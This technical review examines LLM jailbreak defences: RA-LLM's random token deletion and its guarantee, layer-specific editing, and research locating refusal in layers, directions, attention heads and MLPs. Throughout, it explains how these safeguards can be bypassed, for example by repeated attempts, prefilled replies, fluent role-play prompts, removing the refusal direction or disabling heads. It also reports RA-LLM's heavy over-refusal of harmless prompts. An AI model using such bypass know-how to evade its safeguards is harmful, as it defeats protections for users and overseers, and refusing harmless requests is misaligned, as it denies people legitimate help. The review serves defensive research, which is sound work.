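Part of the difference must come from the test questions. Many of XSTest's harmless prompts use alarming words in an innocent sense, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. If "computer process" is dropped from some of the copies, what remains is a question about killing. Search-engine queries rarely have this problem. Because of the vote, refusing about 38% of the damaged copies of a typical prompt would be enough to produce a rejection rate of 93%. A rate of 100% on two models is still surprisingly high, and differences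 in settings or in the list of refusal phrases may have contributed.

On Vicuna, RA-LLM reduced the average attack success rate to about 19% of its undefended level. It reduced the share of harmless XSTest prompts that got an answer even further, to about 7% of its undefended level. In this test, then, RA-LLM blocked innocent questions with alarming words more thoroughly than it blocked actual attacks. This makes its low attack success rates much less impressive, since any program that rejects nearly everything will have them.

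Another limit is that RA-LLM did little to stop requests translated into a language with little training data. These attacks succeeded against Vicuna in 36% of cases without the defence and 32% with it. RA-LLM can only amplify a model's existing tendency to refuse. If the model doesn't recognise a request as harmful in some language, it probably won't recognise copies with tokens dropped either.

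### What the theorem covers

Cao and colleagues support their experiments with a theorem about when RA-LLM is certain to reject an attack. It concerns a harmful request of N tokens into which an attacker inserts a block of M adversarial tokens at any position. Given enough copies, the program will reject the result if two conditions hold. The request has to be long enough,

N ≥ M(1 − p)/p,

and the model has to refuse damaged copies of the plain request often enough,

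q₀ > t + c.

Here q₀ is the chance that the model refuses a damaged copy when meaningless padding tokens stand in for the adversarial ones, taking whichever position gives the lowest value. The remaining term is

c = 1 − C(N, K) / C(N + M, K), with K = (N + M)(1 − p),

where K is the number of tokens that each copy keeps.

Damaged copies that have lost all the adversarial tokens are identical to copies of the padded request, so the model refuses them equally often. The chance that a copy keeps at least one adversarial token is c. Nothing is known about how the model treats these copies, so the proof assumes the worst case, in which the model would have refused all of them with padding and refuses none with the attack. The refusal rate therefore drops by at most c. If it was above t + c with padding, it is still above t with the attack, and the program rejects the request.

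The argument is correct, but its conditions are very hard to meet. The length condition requires each copy to lose at least M tokens, because otherwise no copy could lose the whole adversarial text. At p = 0.3, a request needs at least 47 tokens to meet this condition for a 20-token suffix, the length Jain and colleagues used in their tests. The average input in Cao and colleagues' data is 22.58 tokens long, and at that length the condition holds only for adversarial texts of up to 9 tokens.

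The condition on refusals is far stricter. Cao and colleagues give no numerical values for c, but they can be calculated from the default settings. For a single adversarial token, c is exactly 1 − p, or 0.7. The model must then refuse more than 90% of the damaged copies of the padded request, which is demanding but possible. For two adversarial tokens, c is at least 0.91, because the chance of losing both is at most 0.3². The model would then have to refuse more than 111% of the copies, which is impossible, so at the default settings the guarantee covers only attacks with a single adversarial token.

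Other settings help very little. The chance of deleting all M adversarial tokens is at most pᴹ, so t + c can only be below 1 if pᴹ is greater than t. For a 20-token suffix and t = 0.2, the program would have to delete more than 92% of every copy, leaving the model hardly anything to recognise. If p stayed at 0.3, the threshold t would have to be below 0.3²⁰, so the program would reject a request if the model refused more than about one copy in 29 billion. Almost no harmless request would pass.

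Erase-and-check has a similar guarantee that does cover longer suffixes. If it tries deleting every possible number of tokens from the end of the input, one of the shortened versions is exactly the plain harmful request. It rejects the input if its filter flags any version, so it detects the attack at least as reliably as the filter detects plain harmful requests. RA-LLM needs refusals from more than a fifth of its copies, and random deletion hardly ever removes an entire suffix; for a 47-token request with a 20-token suffix, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁶ per copy. The drawback of erase-and-check is that a single false alarm among its many versions is enough to reject a harmless request, which may explain its poor results on XSTest.

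### Why it stops attacks anyway

A defence can work even when its guarantee is empty. The proof assumes that a suffix still works perfectly after losing 19 of its 20 tokens, but real suffixes are much more fragile because an automated search tunes the exact string. Fewer than one damaged copy in a thousand keeps all 20 tokens. In most copies the attack no longer works, so the model receives a harmful request followed by gibberish and refuses often enough to trigger the rejection. The measured success of RA-LLM therefore depends on the fragility of the attacks tried so far. The theorem doesn't establish that fragility, and nothing prevents an attacker from looking for texts that still work after losing tokens.

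Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, measured this fragility while checking SmoothLLM's guarantee, which assumes that a suffix always fails once at least k of its characters have changed, for some fixed k. On Llama 2, the success rate instead fell roughly exponentially with the number of changed characters and levelled off above zero. Their fitted curve gives a success rate of about 10% after ten adjacent characters are replaced. They also report that PAIR, in which one language model keeps rewriting a request until another complies, tolerates more changes than the suffixes do. They changed characters rather than whole tokens, but their results suggest that fragility is a matter of degree and depends on the attack.

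Some jailbreak prompts contain no separate adversarial text to break, because the harmful intent is spread over the meaning of the whole prompt. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, collected 100 fluent prompts of this kind, including role play and hypothetical scenarios, from more than 40 public sources. They tested several input defences on six downloadable models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check, regardless of how much text erase-and-check removed.

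Four of the six models refused all of these prompts without any defence, so the averages depend mostly on the other two. With SmoothLLM, the attack success rate rose from 24% to 38% on one of those and fell from 56% to 49% on the other, though Pratap and colleagues found that the fall was not statistically significant. They did not test RA-LLM, and the comparison is imperfect because RA-LLM deletes 30% of the tokens, which damages a text more than SmoothLLM's changes to 10% of the characters. In tests by Cao and colleagues, RA-LLM did stop most handwritten jailbreaks, which are also fluent. But its theorem also applies only when the attack is a separate piece of text inserted into a plain request, so it does not cover a request that is itself a disguise.

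### Ten tokens of each reply

RA-LLM recognises a refusal by its opening words. Cao and colleagues generate only ten tokens of the reply to each copy of the prompt with tokens dropped, because refusal phrases usually come at the start, and this reduces the computation the defence needs. Checking so few tokens works because safety-trained models open nearly all their refusals with a few stock phrases. Qi and colleagues started from the same regularity when they argued that safety training is shallow. RA-LLM samples those opening words more times, but it doesn't extend the effect of safety training further into the reply, and it depends on refusals continuing to start in the usual way.

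The check therefore counts a confused apology as a refusal, as in the example about apples. It counts a refusal as compliance if the refusal uses unusual words or comes after the tenth token, and models trained to give partial, safe help instead of a flat refusal may often reply this way. Deeper safety training aims to teach models to turn back after a harmful opening, and the check would miss that too. If an attacker can prefill the model's replies, including the replies to the copies, the check would examine the attacker's words instead of the model's.

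The program also never checks the rest of the reply it delivers. Once a request passes the vote, the user gets the whole original reply.

Phrase matching is a weak point in related defences too. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) compared a version of SmoothLLM that matched phrases with one that used the classifier Llama Guard. The classifier version did better but needed significantly more computation. Using a classifier in RA-LLM would also remove an advantage that Cao and colleagues claim for it, that it needs no outside judge of harm.

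To reduce mistakes, they suggest training the model to begin every refusal of a malicious request with one special token, so that the program has to check only the first token of each reply. This would distinguish refusals from confused apologies, and the check would need even less computation. But the whole defence would then depend on a single token, in the part of the reply where safety training is already concentrated.

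### Attackers who know about the defence

Cao and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. In one, they repeated the adversarial text several times so that more of it would survive the deletions. The success rate against RA-LLM fell from 11% without repetition to between 3% and 6%. But repetition also weakened the attack on the undefended model, where success fell from 100% to between 31% and 46%. Relative to the number of attacks that still worked on the undefended model, RA-LLM let through 10% to 18%, compared with 11% without repetition. Because repetition is a poor attack even without a defence, this test is little evidence of how well RA-LLM works.

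They also ran AutoDAN and TAP directly against the defended model, and neither found a working prompt. They attribute this to RA-LLM answering every rejected input with the same fixed sentence, which gives the search no sign of whether it is getting closer. In the ordinary tests, however, AutoDAN prompts written with no knowledge of RA-LLM got past it on Vicuna 42% of the time. An attacker who knows about a defence can always use attacks that ignore it, so a competent adaptive attack should do at least as well as these. The 0% result therefore reflects a failed search and can't count as evidence of robustness.

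For the remaining test, they added the random deletions to the gradient-based search for suffixes, dropping 30% of the tokens and optimising the rest, but the search made no progress. They suspect that random deletions make its measure of success too noisy, since a suffix that looks good after one set of deletions may look bad after the next. Averaging over many sets of deletions would reduce the noise. They considered optimising the chance of passing the vote itself, but decided against it because each step would take about 20 times as much computation. That is an obstacle for some attackers, but less of one each year as computing gets cheaper.

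None of these tests covers repeated attempts, and Cao and colleagues report success rates for single attempts only. RA-LLM picks new random deletions each time, so a request that fails once may pass later. If an attack works on the undamaged request and the model refuses 30% of the damaged copies, RA-LLM rejects the request 76% of the time, but the chance of getting through in ten attempts is about 93%. If the model refuses half of the copies, an attacker needs more than a hundred attempts for an even chance of getting through. A provider could counter this by limiting repeated requests or by using the same deletions whenever the same text comes back.

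RA-LLM appears to have no published independent test against attacks designed for it. The closest evidence concerns SmoothLLM. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adapted PAIR to that defence and reached success rates of 60%, 8%, 28% and 40% in four tests. PAIR needs no gradients, so random changes to the input don't block it as they blocked the search for suffixes. The same attack would probably succeed less often against RA-LLM, which rejects a request after 5 refusals in 20, whereas SmoothLLM follows the majority. However, the 2026 paper proposes a competing defence, which was a reason to attack SmoothLLM seriously, and nobody seems yet to have had the same reason to attack RA-LLM.

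## Layer-specific editing: what it changes and what it was tested on

Layer-specific editing (LED), which Zhao and colleagues published at a language-processing conference in November 2024, changes the model's weights instead of its input. They look for early layers that refusal depends on and late layers that favour a harmful reply. They then retrain the early layers, and a few in the middle, until the late ones favour a refusal. The editing happens before anyone uses the model, so each request needs only one ordinary run, with no damaged copies of the prompt and no vote.

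### Removing layers until refusal fails

Zhao and colleagues looked for the layers that refusal depends on by deleting runs of consecutive layers from a model, connecting the layers on either side of the gap, and giving the model harmful requests. If the shortened model gave a harmful answer, they gave a point to every layer in the deleted run. After trying runs of many lengths and starting positions, they called the layers with the most points "safety layers". They always kept layer 0, and they deleted at most about half of the network so that the model could still produce meaningful text.

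They did this with 100 harmful requests on Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. All four models answered many more of the requests without their safety layers. Nearly all the points went to early layers. In the successful examples they print, the deleted runs were two to seven layers long and began between layers 2 and 10.

Zhao and colleagues write that the models then behave as if their alignment had been undone, but the attack success rates in their chart stay well below 100%. This is partly because some early layers are also needed to understand a request, and nonsensical replies counted as failed attacks. Llama2-7B answered one request after losing three layers, but produced nonsense after losing a fourth.

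Counting points also identifies the important layers only roughly, because each layer in a run of seven gets a point even if only two of them mattered. And a removal test can show that refusal needs a layer without showing that the layer computes the refusal. Without that layer, the model might read the request less well, missing that it is harmful but still understanding enough of the topic to answer.

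An appendix to the same paper gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. Zhao and colleagues took 50 jailbreak prompts and changed a few tokens in each to make one version that the model refused and another that was harmless. They compared the hidden states of the three versions at each layer. All three were very similar up to about layer 10. After that, the harmless version separated from the other two, while the jailbreak and the refused version stayed close through the middle layers and separated only in the late ones. So the model hardly distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in the first ten or so layers, where most of the safety layers are.

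That fits better with early layers preparing information for a later decision than with their making the decision. It doesn't refute the removal results, since the versions differ by only a few tokens and a small early difference can have large effects later. Zhao and colleagues themselves conclude that jailbreak prompts work mainly by interfering with the later layers.

### Reading words from a hidden state

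Zhao and colleagues search for harmful tendencies in late layers by applying the model's final linear step to the hidden states of every layer, a technique often called the logit lens. For each layer, this roughly indicates the word the model would produce if the network ended there.

They feed the model jailbreak prompts that succeed and note which token the full model produces, for instance "Sure". This is the toxic token, and the toxic score of layer l is

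T(l) = vₗ(toxic token) / max vₗ,

where vₗ holds the scores of all tokens at that layer. In their example, a layer gives "Sorry" 0.6 and "Sure" 0.4, so its toxic score is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A layer is toxic if its average score over the prompts is above 0.5. The layer in the example would therefore count as toxic if it scored the same on the other prompts, even though its preferred word is an apology. The last layer scores 1 whenever the model picks its highest-ranked token, because that token is then the toxic one.

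In the appendix, Zhao and colleagues give a detailed algorithm that uses a different rule. It divides the score of the highest-scoring refusal token by the highest score of any token and selects layers where the result is below 0.5. In the example this gives 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the algorithm would not select the same layer. If "Sure" and "Sorry" were the only candidates, the main-text rule would select a layer once "Sure" had more than a third of the probability, while the appendix rule would require more than two thirds.

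The paper also calls the scores probabilities in some places and logits in others. Logits are the raw numbers from which a model calculates probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the ratio between the logits. If 0.6 and 0.4 were logits, adding 1 to every logit would raise the toxic score from 0.67 to 0.88 without changing either word's probability. The score therefore only makes sense for probabilities, which Zhao and colleagues presumably meant.

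In Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, the two models later edited, the toxic layers were 29, 30 and 31, the last three of 32.

### Retraining early layers to change late ones

For each toxic layer t, the retraining minimises

L = −log P(Y_safe | X_harm, hₜ),

where X_harm is a harmful request, Y_safe is a refusal and hₜ stands for the hidden states at layer t. The loss is small when the refusal is already readable at that layer. For layer 31 this amounts to ordinary supervised fine-tuning on refusals. Layers 29 and 30 add the demand that the refusal be readable before the network has finished.

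The method leaves the weights of the toxic layers unchanged. In Mistral-7B, Zhao and colleagues edited layers 2 to 6, its safety layers, and layers 13 to 15. In Llama2-7B, they edited layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15. The middle layers had contributed little to refusal in the removal test, but the researchers included them to involve more of the network in the defence.

LED edits early and middle layers to change what the last layers produce, so it is neither shallow in network depth nor a prompt-level defence. But its training data doesn't appear to address output depth. The data consisted of 200 plain harmful requests with refusals, and Zhao and colleagues describe no examples in which a reply starts out harmful and then turns back. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary safety training lacks such examples. LED might still extend the effect of safety training further into the reply, but nobody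 measured this, and the experiments didn't include prefilling.

Zhao and colleagues retrained the model without adversarial examples, but they generated 500 jailbreak prompts to locate the toxic layers, so their claim that LED requires no adversarial examples is true only of the retraining. Since the model never trained on jailbreaks, any resistance to them has to come from learning to refuse plain requests more firmly.

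### Results on text attacks

Zhao and colleagues tested the edited models on plain harmful requests and five jailbreak attacks. Three of these, GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN, also appear in tests of RA-LLM and related defences. The other two are GPTFuzzer, which uses a language model to rewrite handwritten jailbreak templates, and DeepInception, which embeds the request in fictional scenes with characters.

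| Attack | Mistral-7B, without → with LED | Llama2-7B, without → with LED |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 64.8% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| GCG | 100% → 10.9% | 43.3% → 0% |
| PAIR | 85.0% → 8.1% | 2.1% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 100% → 11.2% | 26.5% → 0% |
| GPTFuzzer | 100% → 13.4% | 23.5% → 0.9% |
| DeepInception | 100% → 13.1% | 8.7% → 0.9% |

On Mistral-7B, the average success rate of the five attacks was 11.3% with LED. It was 15.8% with SafeDecoding, which raises the probability of refusal tokens while the model writes, and 23.8% when the model checked its own replies for harm. LED wasn't the best defence in every test. A filter for improbable text stopped all the GCG suffixes, and the self-check let through 8.7% of AutoDAN attacks, slightly fewer than LED.

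LED seemed to reduce helpfulness only slightly. On MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations that a judge model scores out of ten, Mistral-7B fell from 7.26 to 7.08 and Llama2-7B from 6.55 to 6.48. On a second benchmark, Just-Eval, Llama2-7B's average score did not fall, but Mistral-7B's fell from 3.44 to 3.28, and its rating for depth dropped by 11%. Neither benchmark measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, and RA-LLM did very badly on that measure in independent tests.

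#### Which edits make the difference

The same paper compares edits to different layers of Mistral-7B.

| Layers edited | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3% | 17.7% | 13.3% | 39.9% | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0% | 24.8% | 15.0% | 43.0% | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4% | 78.8% | 93.6% | 96.2% | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.4% | 13.4% | 6.64 |
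| 2–6 and 13–15 | 8.1% | 11.2% | 13.4% | 13.1% | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 13.4% | 24.6% | 26.7% | 32.7% | 6.78 |

Editing layer 4 alone cut PAIR's success rate from 85.0% to 12.3%, while editing layer 26 alone only cut it to 78.4%. Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that early layers are crucial to the defence. But editing layer 13, which isn't one of the safety layers, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. So the removal test was not a very good guide to which layers are worth editing.

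A layer's position may explain much of the pattern. An edit at layer 4 or 13 can influence all the computation that follows, whereas an edit at layer 26 has only a few layers left to change the output of layers 29 to 31. An early layer could therefore be a good place to intervene even if it had no special role in safety.

More surprisingly, editing layers 2 to 6 together with 26 to 28 (last row) protected less well against PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer than editing layer 4 alone. One possible reason is that training could reduce the loss by adjusting the late layers, which are close to its targets, and so changed the early layers less. Zhao and colleagues did not test this explanation.

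Zhao and colleagues also compared LED with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only small add-on matrices. After LoRA training on the same data, the five attacks still succeeded about 48% of the time on average. Restricting LoRA to the safety layers significantly improved the defence only against GPTFuzzer. More training data helped considerably, but LoRA still did worse than LED. They suggest that LED does better because it targets several late layers, while LoRA targets only the final output. But the two methods also change the weights differently, and the researchers did not test their explanation directly by running LED with layer 31 as its only target.

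#### Editing the late layers instead

Layer-AdvPatcher, which Ouyang and colleagues introduced in January 2025, changes the layers that LED leaves unedited. It identifies layers that favour agreeable tokens in response to harmful requests, uses them to generate harmful text, and then trains the model to unlearn that text. In a Mistral model, the identified layers were 29 and 30. Harmfulness ratings of the replies mostly fell, but the attack success rate often rose, from 41.35% to 58.65% for GCG and from 62.5% to 75% for PAIR. Attacks that write the request in a cipher still succeeded more than 90% of the time. A model that has unlearned harmful material without learning to refuse may produce replies that neither refuse nor help an attacker much, which could explain why harmfulness ratings fell while attack success rose. The weak results are consistent with the small effect of editing layer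 26 in LED, but Ouyang and colleagues did not compare the two methods, and GCG succeeded far less often on their undefended Mistral model than on that of Zhao and colleagues.

### What the attacks could touch

All five attacks used to test LED were text prompts. None of them changed the model's hidden states or weights, or set the opening words of its reply.

Wu and colleagues present layer-specific editing (LED) as an answer to embedding-level attacks, among which they count soft prompts, sequences of vectors that enter the model in place of the embeddings of real words. The experiments by Zhao and colleagues didn't include any embedding-level attacks, so they can't show that LED stops them. How LED works doesn't establish which attacks it can withstand, though the two are easy to confuse because LED reads hidden states to choose its targets and trains the model to change those states.

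Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier defences because adaptive attacks may overcome them, but they report no adaptive attack on LED. They also don't say whether they generated the jailbreak prompts against the original model or reran each attack on the edited one. A suffix tuned to the original weights could fail after almost any change to them, even one that did nothing for safety, and an attacker who downloads the edited model can search for a new suffix. The results for plain requests and DeepInception are more reassuring because neither depends on an automated search against particular weights. LED cut DeepInception's success rate on Mistral-7B from 100% to 13.1%.

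In another experiment, the edited Mistral-7B judged whether replies were harmful and identified more of the successful attacks than the original model did. This suggests that the edit did more than teach the model a refusal phrase. But a model that had become more likely to label any text harmful would also identify more attacks, and Zhao and colleagues give no figures for harmless replies.

### An independent reproduction

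*DELMAN* (Wang, Weng and colleagues, 2025) compares LED with a defence that writes a link between harmful words and a fixed refusal into the MLP weights of two layers. Zhao and colleagues' paper links to code, but Wang and colleagues state that no official implementation was available, so they rebuilt LED from the description. They trained this version on 200 requests from the HarmBench benchmark, then ran the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks on requests from HarmBench and three other sets.

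LED reduced the average success rate across the three attacks and four sets from 82.1% to 8.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 23.2% to 2.6% on Llama2-7B. It was weakest against GCG on JailbreakBench, where 34% of attacks on Vicuna still succeeded. Wang and colleagues conclude that LED generalises poorly to requests outside its training data. That conclusion depends heavily on this one result, because GCG succeeded only 5% and 6% of the time on the other two unfamiliar sets, barely more than the 3% on HarmBench itself.

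The edit reduced helpfulness far more than the original paper reported. Vicuna's MT-Bench score fell from 6.77 to 3.70, and Llama2-7B's fell from 6.89 to 5.80, a loss of 16%. Zhao and colleagues had edited the same six layers of Llama2-7B and found a loss of 1%. On seven narrower tasks, such as answering factual questions and summarising, the edited Vicuna did almost as well as before. Wang and colleagues point out that MT-Bench tests multi-turn conversations, so the edit may mainly have damaged the model's ability to keep up a conversation.

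It is hard to know how much of this is due to LED itself. The training data and perhaps the settings differed from those of Zhao and colleagues, and researchers proposing a competing defence have little reason to tune LED carefully. Still, the safety gains reappeared, while the loss of usefulness was no longer small. If LED needs careful tuning to keep a model useful, it is harder to apply to new models in practice.

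### Attacks on activations and weights

Wang and colleagues also used only text attacks, and there seems to be no later test of LED against attacks on hidden states or further fine-tuning. The closest evidence comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), which tested several other safeguards built into the weights of downloadable models. It removed each model's refusal direction, a direction in its hidden states whose strength largely determines whether the model refuses. This raised the attack success rate to three to five times its level without an attack, while a stock agreeable opening added less than ten percentage points. LED also works by training a model to refuse, so the same attack might well succeed against it, but this is a guess.

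Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that editing the safety layers does not erase harmful knowledge from the model, and they leave open where that knowledge is and how to remove it. LED makes the model less likely to use this knowledge in its answers. Someone who can change the weights could therefore train the model to answer harmful requests again without having to add the knowledge first. How much training this would take after LED is unknown.

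The chosen layers may not remain the right ones to edit either. Gu et al. (2026), in *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space*, found that a model's most vulnerable layer can change after training meant to make the model more robust. Zhao and colleagues choose the layers once, by analysing the original model. Repeating the layer-removal test on an edited model would show whether refusal still depends on the same few early layers, but they don't report doing this.

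## Where in the network refusal is computed

Zhao and colleagues chose the layers for LED by deleting parts of the network, and nearly all the layers needed for refusal were early ones. Other researchers have traced refusal to the middle of the network, to its last quarter, or to a few dozen attention heads. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because several of the conflicting results come from the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat. The methods also measure different things.

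| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a part | Whether the model still refuses without it | Whether the part computes the refusal or only supplies something the refusal needs |
| Reading hidden states with a simple classifier | Whether harmful and harmless requests differ at a given layer | Whether the model uses that difference |
| Swapping weights between a safety-trained and an untrained model | Which weights safety training changed in a way that matters for refusal | Parts that refusal needs but safety training left alone |
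| Finding a refusal direction | Whether refusal rises and falls with one direction in the hidden states | Which components produce that direction, and what it represents |

### Early layers separate harmful from normal requests

A simple classifier labels a request harmful if w·h + b is above zero, where h is a hidden state and training chooses the weights w and the constant b. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained such classifiers, and very small neural networks, on the last token's hidden state at every layer. The language models came from five families and had 7 to 70 billion parameters.

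On the raw embeddings, the classifiers did little better than guessing. Their accuracy approached 80% after the first layer and passed 95% within the first few layers. Accuracy was about the same for pretrained models without safety training, so the models had apparently learned the distinction from ordinary text.

The model's response to the distinction between harmful and normal requests appeared in later layers. Zhou and colleagues used the logit lens, which LED also uses, to decode hidden states into words. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers, the early layers decoded to nonsense. Around layers 16 to 24, words with a positive tone appeared for normal requests and words with a negative tone for harmful ones, and the last layers turned these into the opening of an answer or a refusal. Pretrained models showed no such tone in the middle layers. Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety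 training connects an existing recognition of harm to a refusal.

They tested this by replacing one hidden state from a harmful request with one from a normal request, in the later part of the network, while the model produced its first token. The attack success rate rose from 11.4% to 78.8% on Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 23.6% on Llama-3-8B, but only from 0% to 1.7% on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The effect on Llama 2 may have been small because the replacement changed only one token position, so later layers could still draw on the rest of the harmful request.

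The classifiers may partly have learned to tell two writing styles apart, because the harmful requests came from existing benchmarks and the normal ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) controlled for this with harmful and harmless prompts that look alike on the surface. A classifier that saw only surface features scored 0.54, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Classifiers reading the internals of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, scored up to 0.99, so the difference between the prompts goes beyond style. But a classifier could also detect harm with a score of 0.95 from a component that did not control refusal.

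The classifiers may also detect resemblance to a harmful request more than harm itself. In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on malicious and ordinary requests in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then applied the classifiers to 100 harmless requests of a kind that models often refuse by mistake. The classifiers labelled these much as they labelled the malicious ones.

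Later layers can change whether a model refuses, even when a classifier can accurately detect harmful prompts at an earlier layer. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied a model that can skip layers to save computation. A classifier at layer 16 separated harmful from harmless prompts with a score of 0.946, yet running or skipping a single later layer could turn a refusal into a harmful answer, or the reverse. These cases don't show how often later layers change the outcome.

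### A direction that controls refusal

Researchers can also look for a feature of the hidden states that changes the model's behaviour when they alter it. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 downloadable chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. A candidate direction is the difference between two averages,

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless,

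where each μ is the mean hidden state at one layer over many requests of that kind. For each model, they found one direction whose removal made the model largely stop refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Either change requires access to the model's internal activations.

Because it works both ways, this is much stronger evidence than a classifier's accuracy. The result has also held up in newer models. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) measured how hidden states shift when added words make a model more likely to refuse. In the eight models tested, subtracting 1.5 times the average shift undid 41% to 92% of the increase in refusals. Shifts of the same size in random directions changed the refusal rate by at most two percentage points.

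The name "refusal direction" describes its effect on the model, and Arditi and colleagues caution that the direction might represent harm or danger instead. Wollschläger and colleagues later found families of directions that can each control refusal, according to the summary in *Minionese* (2026). Another team found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal at different token positions. In their experiments, a model could still represent a request as harmful while a jailbreak suppressed the refusal.

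Arditi and colleagues took the refusal direction from one layer but removed it throughout the network, so the effect of removing it doesn't show which layers produce it.

### A few heads that refusal depends on

In October 2024, four months after their classifier study, Zhou, Yu and colleagues published *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, in which they disabled Llama-2-7B-Chat's 1,024 attention heads one at a time. They found that disabling a single head, chosen separately for each request, raised the average attack success rate from 4% to 64%. For Vicuna-7B, the rate rose from 27% to 55%. Most heads made almost no difference. The most important head for Llama 2 across whole sets of requests was in layer 2, near the bottom of the network.

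These large effects came from disrupting how a head distributes its attention over the request. When Zhou and colleagues instead shrank the output of heads chosen for a whole set of requests, attack success hardly changed. The two methods also selected almost entirely different heads. They suggest that the network has enough redundancy to compensate for the loss of an important head. Alternatively, a disrupted head may pass misleading information to later layers, in which case the 64% partly measures the resulting damage.

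*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) scores each attention head by how strongly its output lines up with the refusal direction, then disables the highest-scoring heads. The tests covered two Llama and two Qwen models with 784 or 1,024 heads each. Disabling a few dozen heads made harmful replies much more common, and Llama-3-8B answered requests it had previously refused. Disabling more than about 200 made the replies very short or incoherent. The paper also proposes training that spreads safety over more heads.

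In Llama-2-7B-Chat, this method picked heads mostly in the middle and upper layers. Several heads in layers 12 and 16 ranked among the top 50 for all 50 requests. This may still be consistent with the finding about layer 2, because a head near the bottom can supply information that refusal depends on without producing the refusal direction itself, and the score would miss such a head. The score also ignores the sign of a head's contribution, so a head that pushes strongly against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally strongly towards it.

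Refusal may be less concentrated in other models. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) concludes that many components in OLMo-3 produce refusal together. The leading head, in layer 16, accounted for 11.7% of the measured effect, and MLPs contributed 38% of the signal at the decision point.

### Which weights carry refusal from one model to another

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (August 2026) copies selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counts the refusals that come back. The main experiments used two pairs of models and at most 30 requests per test. A larger follow-up used RealSafe-R1-7B and the DeepSeek model it came from, which each have 28 layers. It used 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model refused, and 100 harmless requests to measure mistaken refusals.

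| Weights copied | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| First five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 8 | 0 |
| First half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Second half of the network | 44 | 7 |
| All attention weights | 8 | 2 |
| All MLP weights | 61 | 33 |

On every benchmark, copying the MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights, both in this pair and in a Llama-3.1-8B pair. This may be partly because the MLPs are larger. In Llama-3.1-8B, they have about four times as many weights as the attention heads.

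The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Six searches added MLP blocks of four layers one at a time, each time adding the block that helped most, and layers 8 to 11 came first in all six. In two of the searches, however, that block tied with others on refusals and was chosen by a tie-break. In the 100-request test, copying layers 8 to 11 alone restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20 to 23. The second half of the network restored far more than the first half, even though layers 8 to 11 are in the first half. The Llama pair showed the opposite pattern on one benchmark, where the first half restored 18 of 30 refusals and the second half restored none.

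The blocks' effects are also not additive. Six of the seven MLP blocks together produced 64 refusals, and adding the seventh reduced the number to 61. A block's contribution therefore depends on which others are present, so ranking blocks individually can be misleading.

In their study of heads, Zhou and colleagues had tried the opposite swap, putting a pretrained model's attention weights into its safety-trained version. The model stayed nearly as safe as before. So refusal can depend on particular heads even if safety training made little meaningful change to them. Swapping weights can't identify such heads, because both models already have them.

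### From recognising harm to refusing

Most of these findings fit together if recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate steps. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, tested this idea on 18 pairs of pretrained and post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They used classifiers to measure recognition. For refusal, they read each hidden state h through the logit lens and computed

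S(h) = log Σ exp z_r(h) − log Σ exp z_c(h),

where z is a token's score, r runs over words typical of refusals and c over words typical of compliance. The contribution of an attention or MLP step is S after the step minus S before it. If an MLP raises S by 3 on harmful requests and by 1 on harmless ones, it contributes 2 units of refusal specific to harm.

In all 36 models, classifiers could detect harm more easily from attention outputs than from MLP outputs, and the gap was largest in early layers. Post-training didn't consistently make harm easier to detect, but it increased the MLPs' net contribution to refusal in all 18 pairs of models. The last quarter of the layers accounted for a median of 23% of the MLPs' positive contributions before post-training and 64% after.

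The logit lens could exaggerate the role of late layers, because the model's final step is built to read the last hidden state. That alone can't explain the increase after training, since Weng and colleagues used the same lens before and after. Input differences may explain some of it, because only the post-trained models received requests in a chat format. When six pairs of models received identical inputs, the MLPs still contributed more after training, but at varying depths.

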